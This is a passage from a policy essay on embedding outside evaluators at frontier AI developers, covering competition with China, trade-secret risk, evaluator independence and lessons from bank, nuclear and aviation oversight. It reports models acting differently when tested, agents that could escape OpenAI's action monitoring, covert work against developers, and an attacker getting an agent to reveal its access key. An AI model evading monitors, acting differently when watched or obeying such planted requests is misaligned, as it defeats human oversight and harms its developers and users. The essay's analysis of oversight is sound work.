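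Sacks has a stronger point about customers. Axios lists regulatory uncertainty among the reasons businesses are turning to open-weight models, which they can run themselves and no American official can switch off. If Washington held back the best American models until it approved them, some customers would probably choose Chinese ones. Ball cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that an economy benefits from a technology like AI only when people use it widely. On that view, a country could have the best laboratories and still fall behind. This is another argument against pre-release approval rather than monitoring, since monitors who only observe don't delay a model's release.

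Sacks also exaggerates how free Chinese developers are. Kahn notes that China has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content. But those rules do little to slow the training of a frontier model.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang objects to slowing down for a different reason. In September he said that companies are responsible for the safety of their own products and shouldn't release one they aren't confident in, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Nvidia sells more chips when developers move faster. His rule wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

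A rough calculation suggests that monitoring without any limit on pace would be a minor factor in whether China catches up. Suppose the American lead is six months and both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed. The time China would need to catch up is then the lead divided by the fraction by which American progress slows. If monitoring slowed American developers by 1%, China would need 50 years. Even at the French figure of 5.7%, it would need nearly nine. A 25% slowdown would use up the lead in two years, and a complete stop would do so in six months. The calculation is too simple if AI increasingly builds its own successors, because a small early delay could then grow into a large one.

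Access to chips probably matters much more than monitoring. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic credits export controls with helping democratic countries keep a large lead in computing power. The company benefits when Chinese competitors have fewer chips, but those competitors' own efforts to get chips also suggest that they matter. Chinese developers have got round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for many such rentals. Losing that access could well slow Chinese developers far more than monitors are likely to slow OpenAI.

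Amodei's slowdown is harder to reconcile with competition from China. If American companies alone took an extra year or two to reach critical abilities, they would lose a lead of some months. His plan therefore needs China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it can't get enough chips. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that he has called for tighter export controls. He also acknowledges that checking whether authoritarian governments were complying with any agreement would be a challenge. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI might convince Chinese officials that American companies had slowed down, but they could not find out whether Moonshot had.

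## Would monitors endanger trade secrets and security?

Monitors could help Moonshot or another competitor more directly if someone stole an American developer's secrets through them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described in October how Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals, although both companies had promised weeks earlier to let evaluators in. The information needed to judge a risk is often valuable to competitors too.

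### What a developer could lose

A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without paying to train it, and could train away its safeguards. Training methods may be worth as much to an established rival, which could avoid repeating the developer's failed experiments. They are also harder to protect, because a person can memorise a technique but not billions of numbers. A developer also holds its customers' conversations and its lawyers' advice. If it shows legal advice to an outsider, it may lose the right to withhold that advice from an opponent in court, so it has good reason to keep even trusted monitors out of those files.

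*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps how outside evaluators could expose developers' trade secrets. RUSI, a British defence research institute, published the paper, and Google supported the project. Thieves can steal an evaluator's password, or a login may keep working after the evaluator's contract ends. An evaluator who can alter a model could sabotage it. Weights can leak if a developer hands them out, as Meta did in February 2023 when it gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

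Employees already pose many of the same dangers as monitors would. In 2025 prosecutors accused a former Google engineer of stealing details of the company's AI data centres. If 2,000 employees can already read a developer's training code, six monitors would add 0.3% to the number of people who could leak it. The added risk is greater than that, because monitors also have an employer outside the company, whose computers may be easier to break into.

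METR had two security scares in 2026. In March one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer, through an app whose login check had silently failed. An attacker told an agent to reveal its access key, then used about $600,000 of AI credits over three weeks. In May attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems while a bug there exposed some private model outputs. METR (2026) believes that neither attack reached sensitive data. The stolen key gave access only to public models, so the harm was small. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), and may have to defend itself against the same spies as companies that employ thousands.

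Monitors can also improve security. In July and August, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several flaws, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards.

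### Evaluators who also work for rivals

Few organisations can do this work, so competing developers often use the same ones. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, the company ran evaluations for all the major AI developers in 2025. It also sells a tool for monitoring AI agents, which it could improve with what it learns inside a developer. METR's *Updates* list three-week tests of agent monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

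An evaluator can help a developer's rival without passing on a document. If its staff have watched a safeguard fail at one developer, they will probably ask the next developer about the same weakness, and by asking they reveal some of what they learned at the first. This may make both companies safer, but the second benefits from a failure that only the first had to go through.

METR (2026) described its elaborate precautions against leaks in February. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on that evaluation can see what the model writes. New staff practise handling awkward questions. METR warns them not to bet on prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. It also tells them not to confirm that METR *lacks* access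 to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what it does have access to.

Reuters reported that developers and evaluators have discussed stricter measures, such as having an employee watch evaluators as they work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from the others. The second rule is sensible for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would leave too few qualified evaluators, and METR already keeps its Anthropic team's work from its other researchers. Escorting evaluators has a more serious drawback because employees are less likely to admit a problem in front of a colleague who may report the conversation. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

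### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The team can use selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved partway through training, along with relevant training data and records of suspicious behaviour. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can choose what to investigate within that run, and OpenAI has agreed in principle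 to a broader assessment of its monitoring.

Transluce, a research nonprofit, is spending six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after training. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. Goodfire makes tools for studying what happens inside a model, and its researchers will use them to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

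The terms restrict conversations more than an employee would expect. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that OpenAI has a list of pre-approved employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that outsiders need employees to tell them what they are missing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.

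Apollo also can't publish what it hears in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from a mistaken or malicious employee, but it also lets the company keep an accurate account out of the report. Apollo may still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

thezvi thinks OpenAI chose good partners for worthwhile projects, but points out that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to abandon quietly.

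OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and can seek an official statement about anything they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

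Ahmad's point is fair, but it makes the other restrictions harder to justify. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will give assessors source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. Both would be worth far more to a rival than most office conversations. The staff list protects some secrets, since an engineer might otherwise mention an unrelated project. But it also keeps assessors away from people who know about a problem that OpenAI's managers haven't noticed or don't want to discuss.

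### Three dismissals

Even without a list, employees may stay silent if they think talking to evaluators could get them fired. On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information, some of it in connection with an outside evaluator, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three were Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all safety researchers.

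Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI attributed his firing to the way he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had said wrong or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was fired for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing.

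OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It wouldn't give details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. No public evidence shows which account is right.

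Both accounts suggest a problem with the rules. If OpenAI is right, even researchers whose work included dealing with an evaluator misjudged or ignored the limits on what they could share. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished them for cooperating. Either way, the effect on their former colleagues may be similar. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said people still at OpenAI were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones.

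A monitoring law could reduce this fear by letting employees answer any question within a monitor's remit, provided the monitor had to keep their answers confidential. The company could still dismiss someone who sent documents to an evaluator by another route.

### What Anthropic shows METR

OpenAI lets each assessor see only specified material. Anthropic names a few exclusions and lets METR see most of the other material available to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

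Anthropic argues that showing evaluators information it won't publish lets someone outside the company check its claims. In an earlier risk review, it told METR how much "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods, had grown from one model to the next. Anthropic didn't want to publish the figure, but its safety argument relied partly on the new model being similar to earlier ones, and METR could assess that claim for readers who couldn't.

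### How other fields keep secrets

Bank examiners see loans, plans and weaknesses that competitors would like to see. Their reports belong to the regulator, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts them from public requests. Since 2006 banks have also been able to show a regulator legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from others. If Congress gave AI developers the same protection, monitors could read legal files when they needed to. But the law shouldn't copy the secrecy that hid the FDIC's letters about cryptocurrency.

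Criminal law backs up these rules. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. The Act doesn't cover most private evaluators. A separate law against stealing trade secrets covers everyone and carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner. A private monitor who was merely indiscreet probably wouldn't be guilty under either law, so a monitoring statute would need to make such leaks an offence.

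Penalties don't stop every leak. In 2014 a former New York Fed bank examiner, then at Goldman Sachs, obtained confidential documents from a friend still at the Fed. Both men pleaded guilty. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. A waiting period before a monitor could join a competitor would make this kind of leak less likely.

People who handle classified information must pass a government background investigation to get a security clearance, and even then they may see only what their work requires. Requiring clearances would help keep foreign agents out of monitoring teams. But clearances can take months, and foreign nationals generally can't get them, which would rule out many AI researchers. The requirement would also let the government decide who could monitor a company, a drawback for anyone who chose private monitors to limit government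 involvement.

Patent lawsuits are a more practical model, because companies in those cases have to show source code to experts working for a competitor. The standard order in Northern California's federal court requires the code to be kept on a computer with no internet connection, in a secured room, and forbids the experts to copy it to another device. It also bars people who have seen the code from helping write patent applications on the same subject for two years after the case.

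In a similar arrangement in the summer, OpenAI escorted the METR and Redwood researchers and gave them devices that never left its premises. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, since a developer that knew their test questions could train a model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to protect both sides' secrets.

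### Which checks need which secrets?

Monitors don't need access to every secret for every check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance and would give auditors access in proportion to the level and scope of the audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 was the best practice when the paper appeared in January. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and assess the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

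The table applies this idea to four questions. The levels are approximate.

| Question | What a monitor needs to see | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model help someone make a weapon? | The model's answers, with and without safeguards | 1 |
| Does the company follow its safety plan? | Test records, internal decisions, use of computing power, and staff | 2 |
| Does a model have a hidden goal? | Weights and training data, which can stay on company computers | 2 or higher |
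| Is the company deceiving its monitors? | Records that the company could not have falsified | 4 |

Monitors can check whether a company follows its safety plan without seeing model weights or architecture. If a rival learned that a team had skipped a test, the company would be embarrassed, but the rival would gain little. Embedding monitors is most useful for this check, yet OpenAI's first four assessments leave it out. The need to protect trade secrets can't explain most of that omission.

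Looking for a hidden goal is different because it can expose the most valuable things a developer owns, so strict controls make sense there. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having AI systems summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. A summary is safer to share than the original but less reliable as evidence, particularly if the AI that wrote it belongs to the company under review.

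### Who should decide what stays hidden?

When the company alone decides what is secret, it can hide a failure by calling it intellectual property. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI reported that it had the final say over which evaluators' findings went into its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. After the summer's test of its agent monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Some secrecy was justified, because a list of unfixed flaws would have helped attackers, but readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed anything else.

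METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges a similar weakness in an earlier pilot. Some details that supported its main claims were removed from the report without a note to readers. METR had also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

The newer agreements are better. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. But readers who can't see the missing passage still have to guess who is right. A law could let an administrative law judge read the disputed passage and rule within, say, two weeks. If the passage described a security flaw, the judge could delay publication until the company had fixed it.

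The risk of leaks is mostly a reason to set rules for how monitors work. Monitors should read code and weights on the company's own machines, using logins that expire, and should be able to alter only a separate test copy of a model. A developer should be able to refuse an evaluator that can't protect what it learns, provided the refusal is independently reviewed. Government monitors need the same limits, or hackers could target their office, as Wills fears.

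## Would the monitors be competent and independent?

Rules about logins and redactions are useful only if monitors can recognise a problem and are willing to report it, and critics doubt both. They expect monitors to be too few to read what matters, to know less than the engineers they question, or to become too friendly with those engineers to question them hard. A monitor who misses a danger may be worse than no monitor, because a clean report makes customers and officials less cautious.

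Monitor capture means that monitors come to share the interests or outlook of the firm they watch. Months of working next to likeable people who know more than the monitors do can cause it, even without a bribe.

People who want more oversight of AI raise this objection as often as people who want less. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, says that companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He wants the law to require evaluations and to set how extensive they must be. Sacks, who opposes compulsory evaluators, also questions METR's independence.

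### Six people at a very large company

METR has far less money than Anthropic, as well as far fewer staff. In August, CNBC reported, METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. At its earning rate that month, Anthropic would take in $71 million in less than ten hours.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. He thinks Anthropic weakens its case by comparing the team to bank examiners, because large banks get rotating teams backed by decades of practice. Still, he would rather have METR there than not.

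The criticism that there are too few monitors is weaker than it looks. In 2014, the Federal Reserve's dedicated team for a bank like JPMorgan Chase had 15 to 20 people. JPMorgan had about 240,000 employees, so that is one team member for every 12,000 employees at best, though other agencies had examiners there too. Six monitors at a company of 6,000 would be one for every 1,000. Krell's criticism about practice is stronger. Bank examiners receive standard reports, know what a normal one looks like and can call in specialists from their agency. METR's team has to work out what to ask for and design its own tests.

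Evaluators who aren't embedded have even less time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release but gave it four, and SecureBio cut back its assessment. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says at least 20 business days are often necessary. A team that is already embedded when a model starts training isn't limited to the days just before release.

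More time wouldn't solve the scientific difficulties. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers still can't evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results vary more when they test systems of several agents. Models also increasingly detect when they're being tested, and may behave better as a result. A monitor can't certify that a model is safe if nobody knows how to establish that, but it can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised and described the results honestly. Monitors' reports should stick to such claims, which would also reduce the danger of false assurance.

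Few people have the skills to monitor AI developers. According to Hatheway, most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, has written that it competes directly with those companies for staff. Barnes considers this competition necessary because a developer's safety arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how it trained a model.

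Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power and AI, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. This makes it hard to satisfy critics who object both that monitors would know too little and that they would be too close to the developers. Monitors hired from the developers would be more competent but less independent than career auditors, at least until the auditors learned the subject.

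### METR's friends and funders

Amodei's September essay named METR as a possible evaluator. A few days later, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered "No." METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. It has also disclosed that people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

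Gyges has two complaints about METR's funding. First, METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, meaning free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Second, METR has ties to Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Under an earlier name, Coefficient Giving funded the research group from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits this can't be proved.

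The writer Kevin Bass made a bigger accusation in a post on X that drew nearly 5 million views. He claimed that METR ultimately depends on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose charitable giving is funded partly by Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the accusation without checking it. Forbes has estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, worth over $7 billion in May. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation.

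METR answers that it cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or made at their direction. The donors it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove.

The funding chain is the least convincing part of the case against METR. The RAND money equals about a seventh of the commitments METR announced in August. For it to make METR lenient, a donor would have to care more about Anthropic's share price than about the purpose of the gift, and convey that preference through two other organisations. Nobody has produced evidence of this. The friendships matter more because they can influence a report without anyone intending it. An evaluator who has to write that a friend's team was careless will look for a kinder explanation. Disclosing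 the friendship warns readers about this bias but doesn't remove it from the report.

The same friendships could make METR too hard on OpenAI, whose largest training run it is now studying. If a law made METR's reports binding, a rival could complain that Anthropic's friends were inspecting it, and that complaint would be difficult to dismiss.

METR's own accounts of its work are better evidence that it depends on developers than anything about its donors. In its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early this year, METR let any of them drop out silently until they approved the information it would publish, partly to keep on good terms with them. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood said that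 fear of deterring developers from calling in outsiders influenced how they wrote and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. When METR tested Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

METR stands by its conclusions in these cases, and a captured organisation would hardly have volunteered so much information. The October agreement also gave its team at Anthropic more freedom to publish. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, so METR has a reason to avoid annoying the company.

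A less discussed problem is that METR will partly be judging its own work if it has to decide whether a safety plan like Anthropic's is good enough. METR helped develop the idea of safety plans whose safeguards get stricter as models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted such plans. It can still fairly check whether Anthropic follows its plan.

### Accenture's other business

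On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times reported that, at a minimum, they want frontier AI companies not to own or govern an evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. The letter, which had over 200 signatures by October, also calls for broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation.

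Anthropic announced its work with Accenture on the day the letter came out, and the arrangement fails the second condition. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The September press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest.

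Accenture's role is also hard to reconcile with the independence that Anthropic itself asks of evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out operational as well as financial dependence.

Accenture could reply that it doesn't depend on Anthropic. Its revenue is around $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic paid it $1 billion over five years, that would be only about 0.3% of the total. It also has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, since it announced a similar business partnership with OpenAI a few days before Anthropic's (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). The head of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

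A large parent company does little to protect a monitor from conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's revenue, but the partners who managed the account needed it even if the firm didn't. Accenture's partnership with OpenAI gives it a reason to go easy on both developers, since its consultants recommend both their products to clients. That makes its conflict more serious than METR's.

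thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The letter would bar an evaluator that a developer already owns, but not one that hopes a developer will buy it later. Goodfire will also help OpenAI debug its training, which Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, would treat as a problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is reviewing. She is right that the White House accord doesn't define independence or who qualifies as an evaluator, though Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from stricter qualifications.

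### When people on the inside missed it

Supporters of embedded monitoring rely on the example of nuclear power and banking, so the worst failures in those industries deserve attention.

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held in the pressure. The acid had been leaking for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but hadn't recognised their importance or fully passed on what they knew. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked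 fewer questions.

The inspectors at Davis-Besse had access but lacked the training to understand what they saw, and their superiors were too deferential to FirstEnergy. In autumn 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked for more time, and the commission let the reactor run until mid-February, although it had the power to halt it. The inspector general found that the commission agreed in large part to spare the company the cost. FirstEnergy had also misled the commission about the condition of the lid.

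At the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the main problem was deference. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described a culture in which staff deferred to banks, sought consensus and feared contradicting their bosses. One person he interviewed reported seeing regulatory capture set in within their first three weeks on the job.

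The New York Fed then hired new examiners, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom it placed at Goldman Sachs in 2011. She secretly recorded 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published parts of them in 2014. In one recording, her superior called a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The team asked Goldman about it politely, and afterwards a colleague worried that they had pushed too hard. Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, but her superiors disagreed. The New York Fed fired her after seven months and denied that her findings were the reason. The courts dismissed her lawsuit.

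The recordings show examiners who had excellent access and ample legal powers but were reluctant to offend the bank. They don't prove that Goldman broke any rule, and a few hours out of 46 may not be typical. Segarra's account also suggests that an examiner who stays independent of a bank can be overruled by a boss who hasn't.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were more willing to find faults than to make the bank fix them. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, reported the next month that supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. But they had been slow to see how badly rising interest rates could hurt it, and slow to force a remedy. They were planning to downgrade its rating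 for that risk when it collapsed. Some staff told Barr's team that a policy change had put them under pressure to collect more evidence before acting.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors lacked some of the skill they needed, but their larger fault was that they didn't use their powers in time. AI developers have grown even faster than the bank did. Monitors who take a year to build a case about a model may finish after the company has replaced it.

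Boeing's failure involved a more extreme arrangement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them. Boeing's 737 MAX had software, MCAS, that could push the nose down if a single sensor was faulty. It contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing staff doing this work for the FAA had known about a simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a result he considered catastrophic. They hadn't told the FAA. In a 2016 survey of such staff, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

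These people had plenty of access and skill but no independence, since they worked for the company they were checking. The FAA lacked information because Boeing had not told key officials how powerful it had made MCAS. METR's position at Anthropic is much better than that of these employees. Their closest AI equivalent is the internal team that the White House accord relies on to check a developer's controls.

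Famous disasters are a biased sample, because banks that don't fail get little coverage. The savings banks that lost their supervisors in 1983 took more risks and failed more often, so even imperfect supervisors had evidently been doing some good. Still, all these cases are reasons not to treat access as an achievement in itself, including the access Anthropic has given METR, which is roughly what the inspectors at Davis-Besse had.

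### The same bank, two examiners

Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, measured how much an examiner's employer affects a bank's rating. State and federal officials take turns examining many US banks with state charters, using the same rating scale. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank can't pick the friendlier examiner when it is in trouble. Comparing ratings of the same bank over time therefore removes most of the effect of differences between banks.

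Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who sometimes raised them again at the next visit. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners. More banks failed in states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners' leniency was related to how much weight they gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to how well resourced their agency was. State officials may have been reluctant to be strict with a bank that lends to local employers. The study found no support for the obvious explanation, that examiners hope for jobs at the banks.

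That finding should worry supporters of both kinds of AI monitor. An official who answers to a president eager to beat China has a non-financial reason to be lenient, and so does a nonprofit that needs an invitation to the next training run. Rules against owning developers' shares or accepting their job offers would not remove either reason.

### What would make monitors more independent?

Regulators traditionally rotate inspectors to stop them becoming too friendly with the people they inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most. If capture can begin within three weeks, as Beim's interviewee thought, a seven-year limit is much too long, but a short limit would replace monitors just as they learned how the company works. It would probably work better to rotate only the team's leader every two or three years and have someone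 who has never worked at the company review the team's conclusions.

There is better evidence for pooled funding. Koivula and Tlaie want a common fund, not the developer, to choose and pay assessors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a similar arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported false readings just inside the legal limit. In the experiment, some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

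The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money alone mattered. A judgement about whether a model is deceptive is also much harder to repeat than a measurement of a chimney's emissions. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay their evaluators. Payment itself isn't the problem. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated. An evaluator with a guaranteed fee can more easily risk offending someone than one that depends on donations and free tokens.

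A ban on other business between evaluators and the developers they assess would rule out Accenture's present role, though Accenture could still evaluate a developer whose products it doesn't sell. After Enron, Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling them most kinds of consulting, and the large accounting firms survived. The ban should also stop a company from buying an evaluator that has recently assessed it. These rules would leave fewer evaluators to choose from in a field that, by one estimate NPR quotes, has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

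Several evaluators per developer would help if they checked the same things. ITPro reported that Anthropic expects developers to use more than one at a time. OpenAI already has four, but each covers a different subject, so none will catch another's mistakes. Suppose each team has a 50% chance of missing a serious fault. Two teams that work independently would both miss it 25% of the time. If they use the same methods and have the same friends, the figure could stay close to 50%. Pairing METR with a team from a different background, such as engineers who have assessed aircraft or reactors, would therefore make sense.

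The right to publish is the best remedy for deference, because outsiders can then compare what a monitor wrote with what later happened. Developers have been reluctant to grant it. Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise. On 5 October, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October, and it says the description never fitted all of its discussions. But publication does little to fix a lack of skill. Inspection reports from Davis-Besse were public, and readers couldn't learn from them what the inspectors had failed to understand.

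None of these remedies is secure while the company can dismiss the monitor. Congress could require a developer to show an outside body a good reason, such as a leak, before removing an evaluator. It could also require an official who receives a serious warning to answer it in writing within a few days, which might have helped at Silicon Valley Bank. Neither rule would let monitors halt a developer's work.

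People who oppose all monitors can still argue that honest uncertainty is better than false assurance. They would be right if a clean report led customers or officials to drop precautions they would otherwise take. But customers and officials now rely mostly on what developers publish about themselves, and developers have a stronger interest in good news than METR or even Accenture has. Monitors who state plainly what they couldn't check would improve on that, even if they were somewhat captured.

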